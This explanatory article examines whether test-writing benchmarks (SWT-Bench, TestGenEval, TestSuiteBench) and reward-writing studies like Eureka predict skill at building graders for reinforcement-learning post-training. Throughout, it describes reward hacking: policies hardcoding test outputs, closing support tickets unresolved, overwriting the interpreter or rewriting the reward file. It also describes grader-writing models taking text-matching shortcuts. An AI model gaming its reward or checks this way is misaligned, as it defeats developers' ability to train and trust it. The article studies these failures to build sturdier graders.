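# Do test-writing and reward-writing benchmarks predict skill at building graders for frontier post-training?

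## What graders do in post-training and what building them involves

In language model training, a grader is anything that scores a model's attempt at a task. It can be a test suite that runs the model's code, a script that compares a final number with an answer key, a list of written criteria (a rubric) that a second language model checks one by one, or a mixture of these. Research papers often call a grader a "verifier". Graders are used in post-training, the phase that follows pre-training on a very large body of text, and mainly in reinforcement learning, where the scores determine which of the model's behaviours become more frequent.

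Every training task needs a grader, and developers now want hundreds of thousands of tasks, so language models write many of the graders. It is hard to say how good a given model is at this. Grader engineering covers specifying, writing, checking, hardening and maintaining graders so that training on their scores improves the model as intended. Benchmarks that test it directly, such as VerifierBench and Veritas, appeared only in late 2026. Older benchmarks cover related skills. In SWT-Bench and TestGenEval, models write unit tests (small programs that check one behaviour of a piece of software), and in studies modelled on Eureka, they write reward code for simulated robots. Whether a score on such a proxy benchmark predicts skill at building graders for the strongest models depends on what graders do during training and how their builders spend their time.

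### From verdict to weight update

A task consists of a prompt and a grader. For a bug in a software repository, for example, the prompt describes the bug and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, attempts the task several times from the same prompt. Its attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each attempt, and an optimisation algorithm then changes the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less so. The loop then repeats with new prompts. The scores are the algorithm's only information about what the task's author intended.

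A pass-or-fail grader can err by passing a wrong attempt (a false acceptance) or by failing a correct one (a false rejection). Its true positive rate is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong attempts it rejects. The false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate.

A grader's true positive and true negative rates don't determine what fraction of the rewarded attempts are correct, because that also depends on how often the policy solves the task. Suppose both rates are 0.9. If the policy solves the task one time in four, then out of 100 attempts the grader accepts 22.5 correct ones and 7.5 wrong ones on average, so a quarter of the rewards go to wrong attempts. If the policy solves the task one time in twenty, the same grader accepts 4.5 correct attempts and 9.5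 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong attempts.

A policy can still improve under such conditions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled the training loop mathematically and found that its direction depends on the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate (0.8 for the grader just described). When this difference is above zero, correct attempts become more common and errors mostly slow learning. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. They saw the same change at zero when they trained a small model on Python exercises and deliberately flipped some of the verdicts. But their model assumes that errors are random, with a probability that depends only on whether the attempt was correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the kind of error matters more than its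 rate, because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors but can learn to trigger those that depend on some feature of the attempt, such as its opening words.

According to the survey, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones, mostly because of format or notation. On general-science questions they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong solutions, and language models that act as judges often do too. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Each type of grader has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi attribute the direction of the error to what exactly a grader checks and who built it.

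### Eight attempts at one task

How a single wrong verdict enters the weights is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that much open work on reasoning models has since used. GRPO compares the attempts at a prompt with one another. For each attempt it computes an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

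Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger update when the advantage is larger in magnitude. With pass/fail rewards, if the grader accepts k of G attempts, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

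Now let a policy make eight attempts, of which two are correct. The table gives the advantages under three graders.

| Grader | Accepted | Mean | Standard deviation | Each correct attempt | The accepted wrong attempt | Each other wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 correct | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Rejects everything | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Accepts one wrong attempt | 2 correct, 1 wrong | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

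With the sound grader, the update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. With the grader that rejects everything, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The policy learns nothing from the eight attempts, though the developer has paid for them. A grader that accepted all eight would have the same effect.

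The last row is the harmful one. The wrong attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as that of the correct attempts, whose own advantage falls by a quarter. One third of the total positive advantage now goes to a wrong attempt. A false rejection does similar damage. If the grader accepts only one of the two correct attempts, that one gets +2.65 and the other gets −0.38, so training steers the policy away from a valid solution.

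Accepting a wrong attempt does more harm on hard tasks. If all eight attempts are wrong, a sound grader gives no signal, which does no harm. A grader that accepts one of them gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the group has no correct attempt to compete with it. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

Silent groups, in which all attempts score the same, are common even when the grader is flawless. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, based on the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. A task with a perfect grader can still be useless for a particular policy because it is too easy or too hard, so people who build graders professionally also have to manage task difficulty.

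### What practitioners say the work consists of

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, younger model developers and the startups that sell training tasks to both, half on calls and half in writing. Interviewees consistently put robustness against reward hacking first among the marks of quality. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing the task as intended. In the terms used above, it is a false acceptance that the policy has found. One interviewee gave the examples of a model that searches for a published solution and a model that reads later versions of the code in the repository's history. Developers rarely build a grader that withstands this on the first try; one founder spoke of "many many iterations". Interviewees still put robustness first even though they said models had become less prone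 to reward hacking over the preceding year.

Several interviewees also wanted tasks easy enough for the policy to solve at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Attempt counts this high make sense because rare successes leave most small groups silent. At a 3% success rate, 78% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 14% of groups of 64 and 2% of groups of 128. A success rate of zero also worries builders because the task may be impossible or the grader broken. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Once the policy solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer may drop it for harder ones.

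Most of the prices that interviewees quoted fell between $200 and $2,000 per task, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate by Mechanize, a company in the field, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. On those figures, a bad grader wastes more in computing than it cost to build. One founder rated domain knowledge and skilled prompting above machine-learning expertise for creating tasks, and a researcher also valued a feel for how people use the product. These are the impressions of a small group, many of whom sell what they describe. They show what buyers and sellers care about, but don't measure how any of it affects a trained model.

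*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a June 2026 post by Auriel W, supports this with a first-hand account from the buyers' side. She draws on her work on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and on five years of reading trajectories, the step-by-step records of a model's attempts. She complains that broken training environments make models worse, to the point where a team has to throw away the vendor's material. Two of her examples are clear cases of a badly specified reward. When a coding agent's reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the agent can write the expected outputs into the code without fixing the bug. When a customer-support agent's reward depends on the ticket's status, the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem.

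Her other cases involve the systems around the grader. In one, a simulated sales database returns stale records under load, and the agent acts sensibly on what it sees but is penalized for the result. In another, the environment does not reset fully between episodes, so the policy is rewarded or penalized for things it did not do. Rounding can also do harm if a great action and a mediocre one both score 1.0. Inspecting only the grader's code would not reveal the database or reset faults, so Auriel W insists on reading trajectories and sorting the bad episodes into model failures and environment failures. If the environment causes more than 5% of them, she would fix it before anything else. That threshold is a rule of thumb from one person's experience. In a companion post, *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, she extends the complaint to rubrics by people who have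 spent an afternoon looking up the profession.

### Turning pull requests into graded tasks

Interviews and blog posts contain little detail about procedure. The best public source on it is the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which builds hundreds of thousands of graders from pull requests, the code changes that developers propose to a shared project. A good pull request already includes most of what a task needs: a linked issue that states the problem, a fix that solved it, and tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team converts a pull request into a task.

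A language model first splits each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch, and the pipeline discards any pull request without recognisable tests. An agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) then applies the test patch to the repository and writes a script whose exit code is the verdict. The script can call the developers' own tests, or the agent can write new ones if those have no convenient entry point. The agent can also switch the repository between its buggy and fixed states with two commands. The pipeline accepts the script only if it fails on the buggy state and passes on the fixed one. Otherwise the agent gets the failure as feedback and rewrites the script, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. This retry loop raised the success rate on held-out pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

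A script can satisfy that condition without testing anything, by searching the source files for a line that the fix added. Such a script would fail a correct repair that was worded differently and could pass a broken one that contained the line. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model read every script inside the loop and reject those that match text where they should run code.

On the team's own benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest general models available at the time, wrote scripts that distinguished the two states in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% of cases also passed the detector. For a smaller model the team had trained for this job, the figures were 82.5% and 78.4%. So models take shortcuts when they write graders, much as policies do when they are graded. A benchmark that only checked whether a script distinguishes the two states would have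 ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The team narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about a million candidates and ended with 807,693 tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these have vague descriptions, or tests that do not match them. These get through because the acceptance check runs the grader on only two programs, one known to be wrong and one known to be right, while the error rates that matter in training concern all the other programs a policy might write. In its later report *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team concedes that the check shows a grader runs and can tell the two programs apart, but not that the tests measure what the instruction asks for. In some tasks the tests exercise a function unrelated to the description, or require the original author's spelling mistake in the output, so a policy that follows the instruction fails. The team has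 since added a filter for task quality and a monitor of the policy's behaviour.

### When the reference solution shares the grader's mistake

Software tasks come with a fix that real developers accepted, but for science problems the builder often has to produce the reference solution too, which creates another gap. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi documents this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of open models. The team's "task factory" is a coding agent that works without supervision. It picks a problem with a checkable answer from a question-and-answer site or a research paper, computes the answer, and writes the instruction, the reference solution and the grader. It then runs the reference solution through the grader. Another model attempts the task four times to show how hard it is. The factory produced 9,220 tasks.

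If the reference solution and the grader derive the answer in the same way, a wrong formula can end up in both. The reference solution then passes, so the task looks valid, but the grader rejects every correct attempt. The team calls this a concordant bug and names it as the leading cause of false scores of zero out of four. Builders of hard tasks can easily mistake such a task for a good one, because they hope to find problems that no attempt solves. In training, it would behave like the grader in the middle row of the table. It would be worse if one attempt in eight happened to repeat the builder's mistake, because that attempt would receive the full +2.65.

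*K2-Horizon* addresses this by keeping the two derivations separate and adding an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. Some zero scores remain after this check and reflect real errors in the attempts. On one materials-science task, for example, all four attempts converted a unit by dividing by 1,000 when they should have multiplied.

Besides checking that the reference solution passes, the factory submits empty, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which must score zero. An audit checks whether the agent could access the expected answer, edit the tests or write the reward file. The largest class of exploits the team found came from the setup and had little to do with any one task. The agent had administrator rights in the container where the grader later ran, so it could replace the Python interpreter or leave a process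 running to rewrite the reward. Some graders tested a fixed sample of cases, so a lookup table with 25 entries could pass them. Instructions that forbade a tool were not enforced unless the grader checked for its use.

The factory also uses the attempts as evidence about the task. If every attempt gives the same "wrong" answer, the grader may be wrong. An instruction is ambiguous if every attempt shows the same misreading of a clause. When the grader has rejected a correct answer, the rule is to fix the instruction first, then the format handling, and never to lower the scientific standard.

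Hardening a grader against false acceptances can cause false rejections. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, language models wrote extra tests to close holes in existing graders, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. A builder has to limit both kinds of error at once, on attempts that nobody has seen yet.

### The component skills, and three views of the benchmarks

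Taken together, these accounts break grader engineering down into six skills:

- specifying success, including the parts of the goal that the prompt leaves unsaid;
- coding the check so that it runs reliably and gives the same verdict on the same work;
- accepting correct solutions that the builder did not foresee;
- resisting exploitation by a policy that gains from every gap;
- judging open-ended work, such as a contract or a web page, for which no answer key exists;
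- revising the grader after reading attempts, and again when the policy improves.

There are three possible views on how to estimate a model's skill at building graders from benchmark scores. The first is that writing good tests is the core of the skill. A test that fails on broken code and passes on repaired code is already a small grader, so a model that excels at SWT-Bench or TestGenEval should have most of the skill required. The second is that reward code should be judged by the policy it trains. On this view, inspecting the code or checking its agreement with known verdicts matters much less than the result of a training run, and Eureka-style studies come closest to the right measurement because they include one. The third is that neither proxy is enough and that grader writing must be tested directly, using attempts designed to expose both false acceptances and false rejections. VerifierBench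 and Veritas fit this view.

Few of the researchers who built test-writing and reward-writing benchmarks claimed to measure grader engineering, so the argument that the scores reflect this skill is an inference from the results. Views on that inference differ over three factual questions: whether better tests lead to better trained models, whether a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts carries over to training, and how much of the work in frontier post-training consists of code that can be tested.

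## First view: writing good tests is the core of the skill

For most coding tasks, the grader is a test suite. To prepare training data for its Devstral coding models, for example, Mistral AI had an agent work through software tasks and ran unit tests to judge each final patch, according to *Devstral* (2025). If the tests are the grader, a model that writes better tests writes better graders, at least for code.

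SWT-Bench and the training pipelines use the same acceptance check. A generated test succeeds on SWT-Bench if it fails on the buggy code and passes after the reference fix, and the Qwen team accepts a training grader on the same condition. The benchmark is harder in one respect, because a model sees only the bug report and the broken program, while Qwen's agent can look at the fixed code and often has the developers' tests. To do well on SWT-Bench, a model has to work out the correct behaviour from an informal description and then write a test that runs.

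### From an issue to a score on SWT-Bench

Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, reversed an existing benchmark called SWE-bench, in which models repair real bugs and the developers' tests decide whether the repair works. In SWT-Bench the model writes the tests and the developers' repair decides whether they work. The team started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and ended with 1,983 tasks, 276 of which form a cheaper subset called Lite. Each task runs as follows:

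1. The model receives a user's issue, 318 words long on average, and the repository as it was before the fix, typically more than 1,500 files.
2. It writes a patch that adds or changes tests, without seeing the fix.
3. The harness (the software that runs the evaluation) executes these tests on the original code, where a test that reproduces the bug should fail.
4. The harness applies the developers' fix and executes the tests again.
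5. The task counts as solved if at least one test went from failing to passing and no generated test fails on the fixed code.

The success rate is the share of tasks solved. A second metric, change coverage, is finer:

change coverage = changed lines that the new tests execute ÷ all executable changed lines

"Changed" means changed by the developers' fix. A line counts in the numerator if the new tests run it at least once, even if the old test suite already ran it.

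The first results, from 2024, were low. GPT-4 solved 3.6% of the Lite tasks with tests written in the standard patch format, and 9.4% with a looser format. With SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search, edit and run code, it solved 15.9%, and 18.5% when instructed to run its tests before submitting. Even this best version often produced tests that failed for the wrong reason. It wrote a test that failed on the original code for 46.4% of the tasks, but one that also passed on the fixed code for only 19.2%.

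One experiment in the paper comes close to grading. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if it passed all the generated tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes. In a related comparison, SWE-agent repaired 50 of the 276 Lite issues. At that rate, with one proposed fix per issue, the filter would accept about 10 correct fixes and 11 wrong ones. As a grader, it would have a true positive rate of 0.20 and a false acceptance rate of about 0.05. Because the true positive rate is higher, a policy trained with this grader would still improve in Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, but most of its correct work would go unrewarded.

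The same paper tested whether a model that can fix a bug can also write a test for it. Of the 276 Lite tasks, SWE-agent solved 44 as a test writer and 50 as a repairer. Seven tasks were in both groups, and chance alone would give about eight (44 × 50 ÷ 276). Across agents, however, LogicStar, which developed the benchmark with ETH Zurich, reported in *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024) that those good at repair were also good at writing tests. So a general coding score gives some idea of which model to choose as a test writer, but a model's success at a particular task is no evidence that it can grade that task.

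### Where the scores stand now

By March 2026 the top entry on the SWT-Bench leaderboard, Mistral's DevstralTestGen, had a success rate of 89.1%. It runs on Devstral 2, which Mistral released on 9 December 2025 (Willison, *Devstral 2*, 2025), so the entry was at most a few months old. IBM's e-Otter++, with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 52.5%. The leaderboard scores aren't strictly comparable, because they cover both the Lite tasks and a human-screened subset called Verified, and some entries write stand-alone scripts that don't have to fit into the project's test framework. On Verified, *Echo* (2026) reports 66.3% for a system of the same name. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (July 2026) reports that 78.9% of its system's tests met the fail-to-pass condition on a closely related set of tasks.

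The task seems robust to changes in its setup. TDD-Bench Verified, a separate benchmark drawn from the same source, includes only tasks whose tests its makers had validated. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that models perform similarly on both benchmarks, so a high score is unlikely to be a quirk of one harness. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) extends the task to eight programming languages.

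Claude Opus 4.6 was inconsistent on Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard, which uses a similar task in the business-software language AL. It succeeded 60.4% of the time on average but solved only 37.6% of the tasks in all five of its runs. Someone building thousands of graders can retry the failures if they have a reference fix to identify them. Without one, a 60% average success rate is little help in deciding which graders to trust.

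### TestGenEval and the strength of a whole suite

One good test is enough to solve an SWT-Bench task, but a grader usually has to check many behaviours. *TESTGENEVAL* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) therefore gives models a source file and asks for a complete test file. A smaller task asks for one more test in an existing test file. The benchmark pairs 1,210 source files from 11 Python projects with the developers' own test files, which contain 68,647 tests. It measures coverage, the share of the source file's lines that the tests execute, and mutation score, the share of planted bugs ("mutants") that the tests detect.

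It is easy to get high coverage with tests that check very little. For example, suppose a video game character has 100 health points and a method `damage` that subtracts points. A test that calls `damage(10)` and checks nothing executes every line of the method, so it gets full coverage. If a mutant adds the points instead of subtracting them, that test still passes. A test that also checks that the health is now 90 has the same coverage and detects the mutant. To get a high mutation score, a suite has to distinguish working code from broken code, which is also what a grader has to do.

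In 2024 the best model on TestGenEval, GPT-4o, reached 35.2% coverage and an 18.8% mutation score. It wrote at least one passing test for 64.0% of the files, but only 7.5% of its suites passed in full. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of real files. On TestEval, a benchmark of 210 small self-contained programs, top models already had nearly 100% line coverage, so their coverage scores no longer distinguished them.

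The closest measurements for newer models come from other benchmarks. GPT-5.2's test suites reached more than 99% coverage in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), counting only classes for which the suites ran. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), where models write tests to match a code change, Claude Opus 4.7's passing tests reached 76.8% coverage and a 56.6% mutation score. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's suites detected 75.2% of the mutants and human suites 56.6%, but Claude's detected more because they contained many more tests. Each of its tests detected 0.24 mutants on average, compared with 3.43 for a human test.

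All of these tasks supply the program under test, so a model can run it and copy the output into an assertion. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of SWT-Bench's four, does not supply the program. The model has to write the whole test suite from a detailed written specification of a command-line application. There are 165 applications, with an average of 74 mutants each. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, and the reference suite detects all of them. For comparison, the models also wrote the applications from the same specifications.

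| Model | Mutants its tests detect | Its tests that pass on the reference program | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

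The models understand the specifications, since the better ones can build most of what is in them. Their tests are also mostly valid, but they miss many bugs. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, at 38.1%. Sol chose poorly what to test. In one case it tried a search command on a single file although the specification allowed several, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second file. Opus 5 made a different mistake. It asked a program for an Elvish shell script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the right commands, so a mutant that printed a script for another shell passed. In a training run, both mistakes would lead to false acceptances.

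These results support the first view in one important way, because they show that models that look equal at repair can differ at writing tests. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, but the two models are almost 18 points apart on TestSuiteBench. In *The OpenHands Index*, a comparison of models that uses SWT-Bench for its testing category, Michelini and Neubig likewise found that models were close in repair but Claude was far ahead in testing. Anyone choosing a model to write graders for code would learn more from test-writing scores than from repair scores.

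### A test that requires the exact error message

The main objection concerns correct solutions that differ from the reference. Suppose a function `load_config` crashes with an obscure `AttributeError` when the configuration file is empty, and someone files an issue requesting a clear `ValueError` instead. The developers' fix raises a `ValueError` with the message "Config file is empty". Another programmer might raise the same error with the message "No settings found", which resolves the issue equally well. A third might return an empty configuration without raising an error, which doesn't resolve the issue.

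Here is how three possible tests would treat these programs.

| The test requires | Buggy code | Reference fix | Valid fix with other wording | Wrong fix that raises no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a `ValueError` with the exact message | fails | passes | **fails** | fails |
| a `ValueError` | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| anything except an `AttributeError` | fails | passes | passes | **passes** |

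All three tests succeed on SWT-Bench, whose harness runs only the programs in the first two columns. They also have the same change coverage, since each calls the function on an empty file and executes the same changed lines. Mutation score, the better of TestGenEval's two metrics, would expose the loosest test if one of the mutants returned an empty configuration. But it can also reward the flaw of requiring the exact message, because only the test that does so detects a mutant that alters the wording.

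To find the false rejection, someone has to run the test on other valid solutions. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* uses a language model to produce variants of the reference fix, then runs both the generated test and the developers' test on each. It counts the variants that the developers' test accepts and the generated test rejects. This count would include the fix with other wording, unless the developers' test also requires the exact message. But the paper doesn't use this count in its quality labels. It labels a test "rigorous" if the test meets the fail-to-pass condition and accepts few variants that the developers' test rejects, so the test that requires the exact message could also earn the label. VerifierBench, which tests grader writing directly, includes attempts meant to catch false rejections.

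SWT-Bench probably understates how often this happens in real grader building. Its test writers never see the fix, so they can match the exact message only if the issue or nearby code reveals it. An agent that converts a pull request into a training task can read the message in the fix and copy it into the test. The policy, which sees only the issue, would then lose reward for wording the message differently.

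Defenders of the first view can reply that tests should check only behaviour. The test in the second row of the table does this, and any competent engineer would prefer it. But a model that follows this advice gets the same score as one that ignores it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about what models do by default. Of the assertions that five models wrote while repairing bugs, between 51.5% and 59.7% required an exact value, and only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value or checked for an expected exception. This evidence is suggestive at most, because exact values are often right (a test of 2 + 2 should require 4) and the assertions were working notes that nobody meant to use as graders.

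A test can also be too loose. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a real bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library, which left out brackets when it printed certain fractions and so changed their meaning. One generated test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string, so it accepted a bad fix that avoided the problem by simplifying the input. The test that caught the bad fix required the printed output to match exactly. An exact match is the actual requirement in the SymPy case, whereas in the `load_config` case the exact output only reflects how one developer happened to phrase it. Deciding whether a task requires an exact match is part of specifying it, and therefore part of grader engineering, but fail-to-pass scoring doesn't test that skill.

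Long suites make the problem worse because a grader normally requires every test to pass. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.5% chance of rejecting a given valid solution, the suite has a 39% chance of rejecting it. TestSuiteBench favours long suites, and its validity check uses only the reference program, so a model can rise in the ranking while its suites reject more valid solutions that differ from the reference.

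### Do the tests help when agents write them for themselves?

Chen, Peng and colleagues found little relation between how often coding agents wrote tests and how often they fixed bugs in 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, though one might expect a relation if writing tests were central to judging code. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The team then told two models to write tests and two others not to, and compared each with its earlier runs on the same 500 tasks.

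| Model | Change in the prompt | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tests are worthless. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. Each model ran only once under each prompt, and many runs didn't follow the instruction.

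The study is only limited evidence against the first view, because these files were mostly not graders. They contained more statements that print a value for the agent to read than assertions that check one. An agent can also overrule its own test when it disagrees with the result, which a policy in training can't do with its reward. But the study does rule out using the habit of writing tests as a sign of skill.

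*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests why the average effect might be so small. It compared a repair agent's success with and without tests written by other systems. Tests that met the fail-to-pass condition and were strict about wrong fixes raised the share of bugs repaired from 67.3% to 75.8%. Tests that met the condition but were lax left it at 69.5%. Tests that rejected the reference fix lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%. Across the whole mix of tests, the gain was about 1.9 points, which a comparison on 500 tasks could easily miss.

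That is the best support in this literature for the claim that test quality matters. It is also evidence against using SWT-Bench's success rate to measure test quality, because half of the tests that met the condition gave no benefit. The gain for strict tests may be somewhat inflated, because the paper defines strictness by agreement with the developers' tests and then uses the same tests to judge whether a repair succeeded. A strict test therefore gives the agent some information about the final check.

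*REAgent* (2026) reports that imperfect tests substantially improve repair, even though its system, which first turns an issue into explicit requirements, wrote correct tests in only 23% to 46% of cases. Both results make sense if the system treats a failing test as a hint, but a training algorithm can't treat a reward that way. Work such as HardTestGen, which builds harder tests for programming problems, directly addresses the separate question of whether stronger test suites produce better trained models.

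### Plain prompting against specialised tools

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software around it, so it could be a poor guide to the model's own skill. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, checked how much the software contributes. They ran four specialised test-generation tools, most of them designed around GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six complete Java projects. They compared the tools with a plain prompt that asked for full coverage, followed by up to five rounds in which the model was given its errors to correct. Plain prompting covered 49.95% of the lines and detected 33.8% of the mutants, compared with 42.4% and 28.4% for the best specialised tool on each measure.

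This mostly supports the first view. Techniques such as cutting a method into slices or listing its execution paths had compensated for weak models, and somewhat stronger models no longer needed them. A test-writing score should then depend more on the model than on how clever the tool is. But the plain approach still let the model run its tests and read the errors, so the result doesn't show that a model can write good tests without feedback. The generated tests were also poor in absolute terms, as about 20% didn't compile and almost 43% didn't pass. The three models are old by late-2026 standards.

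The harness can still distort a success rate. In *TestEvo-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 77.5% of the tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 66.1% inside SWE-agent. Harness failures affected 14.1% of the SWE-agent tasks and none of the Claude Code ones, enough to account for the whole gap. The passing tests had nearly the same mutation score in both, at 56.6% and 57.1%. Mutation score is therefore more informative than success rate for someone choosing a model to write graders, although the test with the exact error message would still score higher on it.

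## Second view: reward code should be judged by the policy it trains

A fail-to-pass check or a mutation score measures how a grader handles existing programs. During training, a grader has to score attempts that didn't exist when it was written, and its scores influence what the policy tries next. The second view is therefore that a grader should be judged by training a policy on its scores and seeing what the policy learns.

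*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 graders for robots, comes close to this position. It calls the gain in the trained policy "the quantity that actually matters", ahead of agreement with human labels. Few robotics papers report this gain, because each measurement takes a training run. Studies in which language models write reward code for simulated robots are an exception, since most of them train a policy on each candidate. Eureka is the best known of these studies.

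### The reward design problem

Researchers in this field distinguish the reward, which the learning algorithm maximises, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the result. The reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated, is to find the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A_M(R))]

M is the environment, which consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which actions change the state. A_M is a learning algorithm, and A_M(R) is the policy it produces by training in M on the reward R. The fitness function F assigns a number to the trained policy, and E averages that number over the randomness of training. Whether R is readable or resembles what an expert would write does not affect its score.

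Using F itself as the reward (R = F) often fails. In one Eureka task, a robot arm has to open a cabinet, and F is 1 if the door has moved past a threshold and 0 otherwise. An arm that moves at random almost never opens the cabinet, so nearly every reward is zero and the policy has little to learn from. A "shaped" reward gives partial credit for progress, such as bringing the gripper close to the handle. This speeds up learning when the shaping is good, but a badly shaped reward can train the arm to hover near the handle and never pull.

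### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the shaped reward. One search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes, without any existing reward code.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, independently of one another. In every environment at least one of the first 16 ran without errors.
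3. The simulator trains a policy on each working candidate, in parallel on graphics processors.
4. The program measures F for each policy and keeps the reward function with the best result.
5. GPT-4 receives that function, along with a record of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

A search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they could try up to 400 reward functions per task. They then trained five new policies with the final reward function and averaged the results.

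They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot, against reward functions by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks in one suite and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract describes the 83% as outperforming human experts, but the count seems to include ties. To compare tasks with different scales, Ma and colleagues used a normalised score:

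normalised score = (Eureka − Sparse) ÷ |Human − Sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on F, and a score of 1 means parity with the human-written reward. Eureka reports an average improvement of 52% over human rewards, after limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate. The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions, because the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, but only Eureka's rewards went through a search that selected on F.

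Two further experiments tested the source of the gains. Removing the term-by-term record in step 5 lowered the average normalised score on the first suite by 28.6%. Sampling 32 rewards at the start also worked worse than sampling two rounds of 16, so the feedback helped beyond the extra attempts.

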